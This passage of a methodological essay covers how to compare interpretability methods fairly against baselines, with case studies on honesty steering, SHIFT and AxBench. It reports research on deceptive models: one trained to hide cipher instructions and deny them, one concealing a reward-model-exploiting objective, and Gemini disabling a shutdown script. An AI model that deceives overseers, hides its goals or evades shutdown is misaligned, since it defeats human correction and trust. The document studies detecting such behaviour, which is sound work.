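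### Compute and borrowed tools

A tester should record one-off compute and compute per query separately, because a method can use a lot of one and little of the other. Fine-tuning uses compute for training but then adds little per query. A long few-shot prompt takes no compute to prepare, but the model must process it again with every question.

Allowing one method more samples per query than another could reverse their ranking. Wang and colleagues compared four samples from a model given a good honesty prompt with a single sample from an honesty-trained model. In four of their five tests, the four samples contained an honest answer more often than the single sample was honest. The compute needed per query may even determine whether anyone uses a monitor that has to read every conversation.

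The cost of training sparse autoencoders is hard to count in a comparison because researchers often use ones that others have trained. Sheshadri and colleagues used autoencoders that the company Goodfire had already trained and released for Llama 3.3 70B. They paid nothing for the training, but anyone who wants to use an autoencoder on a model that has no public one has to pay to train it.

Let T be the cost of training and labelling the autoencoder, u the cost of using it on one task, and b the cost of the baseline on one task. If u is less than b, the autoencoder becomes cheaper after T/(b − u) tasks. For example, if T is $50,000, u is $20 and b is $70, it breaks even after 1,000 tasks. A team that borrows an autoencoder already trained and labelled saves money from the first task, while a team that trains one for only 20 tasks spends $2,500 per task on training and labelling alone.

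Reporting only one of these costs would be misleading. A reasonable rule is to count what the intended user would pay and to report T separately for readers in a different position. The same rule applies to the baseline. The cost of prompting need not include training the target model, since every method requires that model, but a larger helper model should count at its price per call.

### When a restriction is legitimate

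Even identical rules can favour one side, so each restriction needs to be one that the situation motivating the task would impose. Any other restriction is a handicap, and a win under it shows little about how the methods would compare in that situation.

Wang and colleagues barred all methods from using what they call task-specific supervision, which includes labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers from their tests. They had these labels for scoring, but the ban is legitimate because honesty matters most when people cannot check the answer and so would have no labels. This may happen because the model has information they lack or because the question concerns its own goals. Methods could still use honesty examples from unrelated settings, which anyone could produce.

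In one of their tests, they trained a model to follow secret instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny having received any. A person could break the cipher in a few minutes, which would reveal every lie. But the cipher stands for knowledge that overseers lack, such as a security flaw too subtle for them to recognise, so no method may rely on decoding it.

A handicap usually comes from a ban with no such reason behind it. Suppose researchers study an open model on their own computers and read its activations, but forbid the baseline to prefill its answers. They can't justify this by pointing out that some companies don't offer prefilling to outside users, because those users can't read the activations either. The situation used to justify a restriction must also be consistent with the other rows of the ledger.

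Assumptions that help a method need the same scrutiny, because they may also make a simpler baseline possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that an honest version of a model could help auditors if they can verify its confessions. But they point out that auditors who can do this could also sample the original model several times and check whether any answer is honest.

Some published tasks include a restriction in their definition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data as an example of a good proxy task. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave much more widely. The ban on changing the data is legitimate if a developer needs those examples and cannot tell what in them causes the wider problem, but it is a handicap if the developer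 could simply replace them.

The legitimacy test also applies to interventions. An honesty method that makes a model refuse harmless role-play would be unsuitable for a public chatbot, but auditors could still use it when questioning a separate copy of the model. Both methods in a comparison should meet the requirements of the same use, because a method that has to preserve everything customers want has a harder problem to solve than one that may be used on a separate copy.

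### Running the experiment that defines the answer

Suppose a test asks whether a model would still recommend a particular drug if the prompt did not mention the patient's age. The tester gets the correct answer by deleting the age and sampling the model again. A participant who can do the same will score perfectly without explaining anything.

If the test is meant to measure how informative an explanation or tool is, this experiment has to be off limits to everyone, and so do interventions that approximate it, such as suppressing the model's representation of the patient's age. For this reason, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) restricts its tools to reading the model.

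This ban fails the legitimacy test, because anyone who has the model could run the experiment. It is still a sensible rule for measurement, just as an exam on mental arithmetic forbids calculators. A win under the ban shows that a tool provides useful information about the model's behaviour, but not that someone with a practical question should use it instead of editing the prompt.

To test a claim that a tool is useful in practice, researchers should allow the baseline to include experiments. For example, the Google DeepMind team reworded the prompt to find out why Gemini had disabled a shutdown script. The tool would have a practical advantage only where such an experiment is expensive, dangerous or impossible to set up, or where nobody knows which edit to try.

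### The honesty example

Marks's example of a fair fight involves a technique that makes a model more honest using white-box access and some data related to honesty. He would compare it with instructing the model to be honest, giving it the honesty data as few-shot examples, and fine-tuning it on that data. He doesn't specify the technique, so the ledger below uses a steering vector. The first two rows follow from his example, and the others are one reasonable way to fill in the rest.

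| Affordance | Allowed to all four | Steering vector | Instruction | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | White-box | Reads and changes activations | Samples answers | Samples answers | Updates weights |
| Data | The same honesty examples, none from the test | All, as honest and dishonest pairs | None | As many as fit | All |
| Helper models | One model to generate the examples | Uses the examples | None | Uses the examples | Uses the examples |
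| Human labour | The same number of hours | Choosing layer and strength | Trying different wordings | Choosing examples | Choosing training settings |
| Prior knowledge | That the model sometimes lies, but not when | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| One-off compute | Enough for one training run | One pass over the examples | None | None | The training run |
| Compute per query | One answer | One addition per token | A few extra tokens | All the examples again | Nothing extra |
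| Permitted interventions | Any change that leaves the model usable | Activations | Prompt | Prompt | Weights |

The methods use very different amounts of the permitted resources, which is acceptable because each could have used more. The instruction is the easiest baseline to beat, and comparing the steering vector with it alone would give the steering vector all the data. Fine-tuning is the hardest baseline listed here to beat because it can use all the examples and has the same white-box access as the steering vector.

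In a similar comparison by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on honesty data raised the average honesty rate across the five tests from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Prompting and honesty steering also helped on their own, but steering did worse than the simple prompting and fine-tuning methods.

The methods used unequal amounts of data. The few-shot prompt contained 128 examples, and the fine-tuning set came from a collection of about 10,000 system prompts. The researchers computed the steering vector from a single pair of conversations, one in which the model confessed to harmful goals and one in which it denied them. The result therefore compares fine-tuning on a large dataset with steering from one pair. Steering could have used more of the data, and a vector averaged over thousands of pairs might have done better or worse.

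Another difference favoured steering. The researchers had tried simpler pairs on their tests and found that this one worked best. Judging this required recognising honest answers in those tests, and a real user would not have that information under the ban on task-specific supervision. The ledger should record such choices for every method, including the choice of the best prompt.

The 65% figure also comes from combining fine-tuning with a prompt. Honesty prompts generally improved steered models too, so the right comparison is with a steered model that also gets a prompt. Wang and colleagues advise caution about the methods that did poorly, because some might improve with dedicated development. Their results are good evidence for using fine-tuning and prompts to make models honest at present, but weaker evidence about what steering could achieve with the same data and effort.

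### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model without telling them its hidden objective. What the teams were allowed to use differed in several ways at once.

The model was a modified Claude Haiku 3.5. Wang and colleagues, who later reused it, describe its training. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The makers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it developed a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models liked. They also trained it to conceal this goal.

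Three teams had the model's weights and could search its training data. The fourth had no training data and could only query the model through an interface. The first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not, as Sheshadri and colleagues also report.

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | One team, which failed | No team |
| Model weights | No team | Three teams, which all succeeded |

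Because two cells are empty, the result cannot show whether the successful teams needed the weights, the training data or both. The team that failed may also have been less skilled or less lucky. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

The training data are an especially strong rival explanation for the success, since they included documents that openly described the biases. A team that had noticed the chocolate bias could search for it and read about the rest. A developer auditing its own model can legitimately use this access, but it prevents anyone from attributing the success to the weights.

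Having the weights is also different from using an interpretability method. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour, and analysis of the training data. A team's account of how it reached the answer can show that an autoencoder gave it a useful lead, but not that the team would have failed without the autoencoder, because the same people could have found another lead in the data or by questioning the model. Marks has since written that the study did not show interpretability to be the most effective way to win the game, and that some behavioural techniques also worked well.

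Later experiments on the same model support that caution. Prefilling the model's response or having it write in a role other than the assistant can produce text suggesting that it knows about its hidden goal. Wang and colleagues also found that four samples with an honesty prompt were about as likely to include an honest answer as one sample from their best method. These researchers could recognise a true confession because, unlike the original team, they already knew the objective. Their results show that black-box questioning can extract the information, but not that a team that didn't know the objective would have recognised it.

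The game is good evidence that people can discover a hidden objective in a model when they have its weights and training data, but very little evidence about how much interpretability added. To measure that, researchers would need at least two groups, each with several teams and the same weights, data, time and general tools, and would give the autoencoder to only one group. Another group with the training data but only an interface to the model would help separate the value of the data from that of the weights.

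Sheshadri and colleagues note that human auditors are scarce and cannot play again once they know the answer. Language-model agents can repeat the investigation as often as the budget allows. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved this auditing game 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A fair comparison between two groups of agents therefore requires the same number of runs as well as the same access. Because these agents had all three kinds of tool, neither percentage measures what interpretability contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare them with agents that had only the chat and data-analysis tools.

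## Finding the strongest alternative, with a worked case

Once the ledger is filled in, the tester looks for the strongest baseline allowed under it. A technique's true gain is its score minus the best score among all allowed baselines, including those the tester doesn't know about. Trying another baseline can therefore only lower the measured gain or leave it unchanged.

People who develop a technique often struggle to find its strongest rival, because they know the technique well and tend to think of alternatives that resemble it. When Marks's team tested SHIFT, its method for removing a gender cue from a profession classifier, the team used the only reasonable baseline it could think of and missed word deletion. Marks now argues that a method should beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its author knows. Researchers can't prove that they have found that baseline, but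 they can search for it in a way that others can check.

The task in that case was to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

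### The least information that solves the task

Before running anything, the tester should ask what is the least someone would need to know to do the task. For the biographies, knowing which words occur is probably enough, since "patients" suggests a nurse and "dissertation" a professor wherever they appear. The misleading cue, gender, seems just as simple, because a few pronouns and titles reveal it for most people. If both guesses are right, a good classifier only has to count words and ignore about a dozen of them.

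The tester can check such guesses by removing information until accuracy falls, for instance by shuffling the words or cutting the text short. Tim Hua ran a test of this kind in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, gives each token a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Averaging these lists over a biography preserves some information about which words occur but none about their order. Hua trained a probe on these averages, using unbiased data, and it classified 89% of the biographies correctly. This worked less well for another model he tried, but it shows that the task requires very little of what a language model computes.

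It also limits what we can conclude from success on the task. If counting words is enough to do well, a technique that succeeds may have found nothing more abstract than words.

### A ladder of baselines

The next step is to work through a standard list, from methods that use almost nothing to methods that use everything the ledger allows.

| Baseline | How it works | For nurses and professors |
|---|---|---|
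| Majority class | Always gives the most common answer | Scores 50% on the balanced test |
| Keyword rule | Applies a short list written by hand | Answer "nurse" if the text mentions patients |
| Word-count classifier | Learns a weight for each word | Learns "clinic", but also "she" |
| Edited training data | Removes, adds or rewrites examples, then trains as usual | Delete "he", "she" and similar words |
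| Plain prompt | Asks a language model for the answer | Ask for the person's profession |
| Optimised prompt | Tries many wordings and keeps the best | Tell the model to ignore gender |
| Few-shot examples | Adds solved cases to the prompt | Show male professors and female nurses, the only cases available |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model's weights on the solved cases | Likely to learn gender too |
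| Dense probe | Uses the activations without interpreting them | Remove a "he" minus "she" direction, then fit the classifier |

The tester should run every baseline the ledger allows, because more elaborate baselines are not always stronger. Fine-tuning was the hardest to beat in the honesty example, where the training data were good. Here the data contain a gender cue, and fine-tuning on them would probably teach the model to rely on it. Editing the data takes almost no work and removes the cue before training begins.

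Simple rules are also worth trying seriously. The researchers who built this dataset cut the first sentence from each biography because it states the person's occupation, but the rest of the text may still name it. One biography that Hua quotes lists "Staff Nurse" among the person's earlier jobs. A rule that looks for a few job titles might therefore do well, and would take minutes to write.

Whether prompting is a serious alternative depends on which helper models the ledger allows. Marks and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a tiny model never trained to follow instructions, so asking it for a profession would probably not work. A modern assistant would almost certainly do the task well from a plain prompt. If the ledger allows such a helper, the remaining reason to train a classifier is that it costs less to run on many texts.

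For a claim about human understanding, the dense probe is the most important baseline. In this case, a researcher could compute a difference-in-means direction from ordinary web sentences containing "he" or "she" and remove it from the activations before training the classifier, without interpreting any features. Marks and colleagues did not include such a baseline. Their rules barred data that isolate the misleading cue, so a researcher adding this baseline would have to record in the ledger whether web sentences sorted by pronoun count as such data.

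### Getting help from outside

A standard list of baselines will still miss alternatives specific to the task. The easiest way to find these is to read what earlier users of the dataset did, starting with the paper that introduced it. Another way is to ask someone with no stake in the technique to beat it. This person should get the ledger, the training data, the score to beat and a fixed number of hours, but not the test labels. A reward for winning would help, since it gives them a reason to try hard to beat the technique.

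A language-model agent can also search for the rival method, and it can try far more variants in the same time. It needs stricter isolation from the test set, because if it can score its attempts there, it may choose one that suits only those examples. Whoever finds the rival method, the tester should run it on the test set only once, after its settings are fixed.

If a simple method matches or beats the technique, the tester changes the task so that the simple method should fail, and tests everything again. Researchers have applied most of this procedure to SHIFT, though in a different order and largely after publication.

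### How SHIFT works

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 397,340 biographies taken from web pages and covering people in 28 occupations. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in the text.

Marks and colleagues averaged Pythia-70M's layer-4 activations over each biography and trained a linear probe on the averages, using only male professors and female nurses. On the balanced test, the probe got 61.9% of professions right, and 24.4% in the worst of the four groups. Its answers matched what one would guess from gender alone 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender. (Hua, who worked from an earlier version of the paper, gives the probe's accuracy as 63%.)

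SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is a four-step method meant to repair this classifier without any examples of male nurses or female professors.

1. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that the classifier relies on. The effect of a feature on a biography x is m(x with the feature set to zero) − m(x), where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from gradients and keep the features with large effects. For Pythia-70M they kept 67.
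2. Have a person judge each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers judged 55 features to be irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-associated words in women's biographies and promoted "husband". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model reads a biography. This raised accuracy to 88.5%, with 76.0% in the worst group.
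4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies, using activations from the altered model. Accuracy rose to 93.1%, with 89.0% in the worst group.

The last step did not bring the gender cue back, even though gender still predicts every training label, because the altered activations no longer gave the probe much information about gender. A probe trained on balanced data, which SHIFT was not allowed to use, reached 93.0%, with 91.9% in the worst group.

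The published comparison included a good check on whether the method works as intended. Setting 55 random features to zero left accuracy at 61.8%, so the choice of features mattered. The only serious rival was an adapted method called concept bottleneck probing. The researchers chose 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's representation of each keyword, and trained a classifier on the 20 similarities. The classifier reached 83.3% accuracy on Pythia-70M.

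On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the rival method did better, scoring 90.2%, with 86.7% in the worst group. SHIFT scored 76.0% and 50.0% without retraining, and 95.0% and 92.9% with it. In both models, SHIFT with retraining clearly beat the only competing method tested under the same rules.

### Deleting the gendered words

Hua edited the training data and left the model unchanged. He deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the same biased set of male professors and female nurses. Using activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. The table compares the results on Pythia-70M.

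| Method | Layer the probe reads | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased probe | 4 | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 4 | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Word deletion | 4 | 86.5% | Not reported |
| Word deletion | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 4 | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Word deletion matches SHIFT with retraining if it can use layer 1, but trails it by 6.6 points if it must use layer 4. Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 because the biased probe did best there on held-out biographies from the biased set, so their choice required no balanced data. Hua does not say how he chose layer 1. If he compared layers on the balanced test, he used information that was not available to SHIFT, and 93.7% is too high for a fair comparison.

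One could choose the layer within the original rules by deleting the gendered words, training a probe at each layer, and keeping the layer that does best on held-out biased biographies. This would take very little compute and would show whether the tie holds under those rules. SHIFT should get the same choice of layers, since it might also do better at layer 1.

Another of Hua's results suggests that the tie is not specific to one layer. Using a different model, he deleted the gendered words and trained a probe directly on the averaged embeddings. It scored 92.7% on unbiased biographies, compared with 89% for the probe trained on unbiased data. The difference comes from a single run and may be chance, but such a high score without any of the model's later layers supports his view that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do.

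The choice of layer also affects how well the untreated classifier performs. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifier did equally well on the biased data at many layers, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the layer where it generalised worst. They disclose this and explain that they wanted the most room for improvement. This is a reasonable way to build a test bed, but it makes the rise from 67.7% to 95.0% a poor estimate of how much SHIFT would help someone who had picked a layer at random.

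Hua also tested which of the 55 features accounted for the improvement. Ten came from the embedding layer, where a feature can respond only to the token itself. Removing these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found similar overall accuracy, with 86% for removing the embedding features, 84% for the later ones and 88% for both. Most of SHIFT's improvement before retraining can therefore come from making the model ignore certain words, which is roughly what deleting those words from the text does.

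### The baseline was already in the literature

De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried word deletion before Marks and colleagues ran their experiment, in the paper that introduced the dataset. They deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms", and trained three kinds of classifier, including a word-count classifier, with and without these words. Deleting the words reduced the differences between men and women while preserving overall accuracy.

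Later researchers treated the edited biographies as a standard version of the data. *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports results on both the original and the edited versions, and *TaCo* (2023) describes building a similar dataset without explicit gender indicators. Anyone who looked up how others had removed gender from these biographies would have found the method.

Marks and colleagues discussed earlier work on misleading cues but set most of it aside because it relied on labelled data in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Their task didn't allow such data, but deleting words doesn't require it. A search for general methods can miss a trick that works on one dataset, so the tester should also search by dataset.

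### What Marks conceded

In his reply to Hua, Marks agreed that someone with the same affordances can match SHIFT on this task, but he still saw two points in SHIFT's favour. The first is that it might work where word deletion fails, although he considers the evidence for this very weak.

That evidence comes from versions of SHIFT that removed no embedding features. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers removed 43 features, none of them from the embedding layer because they considered the available autoencoder for that layer too experimental. The method still reached 95.0% after retraining. On Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues got 90% without retraining by using a newer type of autoencoder at layer 4 alone.

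These results show that SHIFT can remove the gender cue after the embedding layer, but a feature in a later layer may still only detect that "she" appeared in the text. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues observed that many of the features the classifier relied on simply detected gendered pronouns or names. Removing such features does not show that SHIFT could remove a cue that no list of words captures.

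Marks also argues, in what he calls a more minor point, that SHIFT can expose a misleading cue nobody has noticed, whereas you can only delete gendered words if you already suspect that gender is the problem. This would be an advantage, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the task and knew what to look for when they judged the features. A proper test would give the classifier to people who had not been told about the cue and record whether they found it.

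That test would need its own baseline, such as training a word-count classifier on the biased data and reading the words with the largest weights. Since these biographies nearly always refer to their subjects as "he" or "she", and gender predicts every label, the pronouns would presumably rank near the top. Someone who had never thought about gender would then notice the problem within minutes, without an autoencoder. SHIFT is more likely to have an advantage in discovering cues that are spread over many words or depend on context.

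### Tasks on which word deletion should fail

The simple method that won should fail on a harder version of the task, for a reason that doesn't also make the technique fail. The tester should choose the harder version before seeing how the technique performs, since otherwise it is easy to keep changing the task until the technique wins. The tester must also run the simple method on the new task, because it may not fail as expected.

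The obvious candidate is the same data with the gendered words deleted. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) describes using these edited biographies to isolate the effect of words such as "mother". But other words still carry information about gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that significant differences between men and women remained after the deletion.

For nurses and professors, however, word deletion leaves little room for improvement. It already reaches 89.2% in the worst group, and the probe trained on balanced data reaches only 91.9%. Even a perfect repair would add about three points, which would be hard to tell from noise. A tester who wants to use the edited biographies should first look for a pair of occupations where the classifier still does badly in one group after word deletion.

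Marks suggests that an Amazon reviews task might be suitable. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish reviews of two kinds of product, such as books and CDs, on data where one kind had only positive reviews and the other only negative. The classifier then had to recognise the product whether or not the reviewer liked it. Opinions are harder to delete than pronouns, because someone can write "I returned it after two days" without using any negative words.

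Still, word deletion is only one way to edit data. If the ledger allows a helper model, that model could rewrite every review in a neutral tone before training. The Amazon task would be good evidence for SHIFT only if SHIFT also beat this baseline.

Karvonen and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with word deletion on either dataset. Neither did Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a larger set of tests for sparse autoencoders. It includes a version of SHIFT on four pairs of occupations and four pairs of products. The score is

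S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before),

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracies before and after removing features, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the property of interest. A score of 1 means that the removal recovered everything the bias had cost. With the Pythia-70M figures above, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 and word deletion at the same layer would score 0.79.

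The benchmark is meant to rank autoencoders, and it can do that without outside competitors. Its baseline for this test is principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers treat these directions as if they were features. The comparison can show that an autoencoder divides up the activations more usefully than an older method does, but not that the activations need to be divided up at all.

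The benchmark also drops a restriction that made the original task hard. SHIFT was meant for situations without labelled data that separate the unwanted cue, such as gender, from the correct answer, and it relied on a person to judge which features to remove. The benchmark instead chooses the features with a probe trained to predict the cue. A rival method with such labelled data could train an unbiased classifier on them directly. High scores on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that SHIFT would beat other methods under the original restriction.

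The 2024 tests contain another example of why researchers have to rerun the whole ladder after any change. On Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifiers relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task by removing features related to profession and measuring how well the classifiers then recognised gender. Their best results rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists.

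Word deletion would be awkward here because many words hint at a profession. But an even simpler baseline, a keyword rule that counts "he" and "she", should be almost perfect because the gender labels came from the pronouns.

Hua cites these tests and a 2025 study by Casademunt and colleagues as follow-ups that used more complex data and found promising results, but he considers their settings still fairly artificial. Marks guessed that, apart from the Amazon reviews, the tasks in the papers Hua cited would not suit a comparison with word deletion.

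Hua would prefer tasks in which the classifier needs information that the model has inferred, rather than information that is obvious from the words. He suggests, for example, using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception, or to remove irrelevant features from a reward model so that it stops favouring flattery. Marks and colleagues had proposed the second idea, but Hua had not seen anyone try it. In each case he would want SHIFT to beat both word deletion and linear probes, preferably by enough to justify training the autoencoders.

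## Comparisons of methods that steer behaviour

Steered answers are harder to score than a classifier's predictions of professions from biographies, because each biography has one correct profession. In the usual steering task, a model's answer must express a chosen concept, stay fluent and follow the user's instruction. If the concept is apple trees and a user asks how to change a bicycle tyre, a good answer explains how to change the tyre and also mentions apple trees. An unsteered model will explain the tyre change fluently without mentioning apple trees, and a model steered too strongly may produce only the word "apple".

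The obvious rival to a steering vector here is a prompt that asks the model to mention apple trees.

### Ten simple topics

Bhalla and colleagues made an early comparison of steering methods in 2024. They chose ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that a model could continue by mentioning any of them. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the coherence of each continuation, including its relevance to the prompt. Human raters also scored 100 outputs from each of the four models tested, and their ratings correlated with the language model's at 0.71 to 0.94.

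The researchers varied the strength of each intervention and plotted its success against coherence. This is more informative than testing one strength, because a method can nearly always gain mentions by damaging the text. The logit lens and tuned lens, which the researchers had extended so that they could change activations as well as read them, did best among the interventions. They succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping coherence close to that of the untouched model. Simply prompting the model to talk about the topic did better than every intervention. (GPT-2 small had no prompting baseline because it was not trained to follow instructions.)

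Scoring outputs on whether they contained a particular word probably helped the two lenses, which work directly with vocabulary tokens. But prompting generally did better on three broader concepts too: religious language, gendered language and French.

Bhalla and colleagues blamed the weak results of sparse autoencoders on noisy labels. A feature labelled as references to coffee, for instance, sometimes encoded beans instead. The probes classified every training and test example correctly but steered poorly, which the researchers attributed to accidental patterns in the training sentences.

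### The steering half of AxBench

AxBench, whose concept-detection scores appeared earlier, also has a much larger steering test. Wu and colleagues ran it on the instruction-following versions of two open Google models, intervening at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each model and layer, they took 500 concepts from the machine-written labels of sparse-autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

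The trained methods received 144 examples per concept. Half were answers that expressed the concept, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The other half were answers to other instructions, and these answers did not express the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

The researchers chose the strength of each intervention separately for every concept. They sampled ten instructions that the methods had not seen in training and generated answers at a fixed set of strengths. They kept the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

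A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three scores is zero. The table applies it to four invented answers to the question about the tyre.

| Answer | c | i | f | Ordinary average | Combined score |
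|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice with no apple trees | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good advice with an awkward mention of an orchard | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Repetitive text about apple trees that touches on tyres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| "Apple apple tree apple apple" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last answer expresses the concept as strongly as possible, but its harmonic mean is zero because the rest of the answer is useless. An ordinary average would give it a third of the maximum score. The harmonic mean also ranks the awkward mention above the repetitive text, so a moderate steering strength usually scores best.

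These are the main results from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (representation fine-tuning, used as a baseline) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (a simpler version that learns one direction per concept) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
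| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same on the smaller model, but prompting scored much higher on the larger one. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the larger model. The sparse autoencoder scored far below all of these, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, closed part of the gap.

Difference in means did badly at steering even though it had been the best method at detecting concepts. Similarly, choosing the autoencoder's features with labelled examples made it much better at detection but left its steering scores on the larger model about the same, at 0.186 and 0.143. A feature can be good at recognising apple trees in a text without making the model write about them.

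### Which side the set-up favoured

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the autoencoder's feature labels, which both helped and hurt the autoencoder. Every concept came with a labelled feature, whereas someone who starts with their own concept may find that the autoencoder has no feature for it. But the labels are machine-written and unreliable. If a feature that encodes beans is labelled "coffee", the autoencoder scores lower because of the labeller's mistake. That result is fair for anyone who plans to pick features by their labels, but it underestimates what someone could do by checking the features first.

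The trained methods also had 144 examples per concept, while the autoencoder in the table had none. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against its features, but stronger evidence against using them when examples are available. Examples will usually be available in practice, because GPT-4o mini can write them from a short description of the concept.

Prompting used no training examples, but a language model wrote the prompts. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, note that these prompts may include worked examples. Some of prompting's lead could therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts. The trained methods had similar help, because a language model wrote their training answers. Testing a plain instruction such as "mention apple trees", written without a model's help, would have shown how much the prompt-writing model contributed.

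The choice of strength favoured the interventions, because each was tried at several strengths per concept and the best was kept, while a prompt has no strength to adjust. A tester could give prompting the same opportunity by writing several prompts and choosing the best on the same five instructions. However, five instructions are a small sample, so the search will sometimes have picked a poor strength.

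Prompting's most important advantage in AxBench is that every concept has a short written description, which can go in a prompt. The benchmark therefore can't measure how steering compares with prompting on a property that researchers can locate in the activations but struggle to put into words.

Others have criticised the choice of tasks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from autoencoder features are often very narrow, and that the test instructions are a general sample rather than designed for the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. The instruction-following check can also be loose. In one later replication, the judge is told to check only whether an answer is on topic, not how informative it is, so a steered model could get a sum wrong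 and still receive full marks.

### Selecting features by their effects

That replication comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, who argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Labels usually describe what activates a feature, so they tend to identify input features. In one example, strengthening a feature that responded to the word "primary" did nothing when the increase was small, and made the model repeat "school" when it was large.

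They identify output features with a score that can be computed without data about the concept. For each feature, they use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens it should promote. They then strengthen the feature while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, which gave steering scores on Gemma-2-9B of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on the AxBench figures and conclude that autoencoders are comparable with supervised methods.

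Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. Rerunning the test without it already raised the scores from 0.191 and 0.140 to 0.293 and 0.387. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total rise came from the rerun without filtering. The paper suggests that its sample of instructions or its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may explain why the rerun scored higher than the original test.

The order in which the scores are averaged and combined may also matter. Arad and colleagues averaged each of the three scores over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is fluent and only about apple trees, with c, i and f equal to 2, 0 and 2, and another is fluent and only about tyres, with 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a combined score of 0, but averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a combined score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so if Wu and colleagues combined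 the scores for each answer separately, this difference would have raised the new figures.

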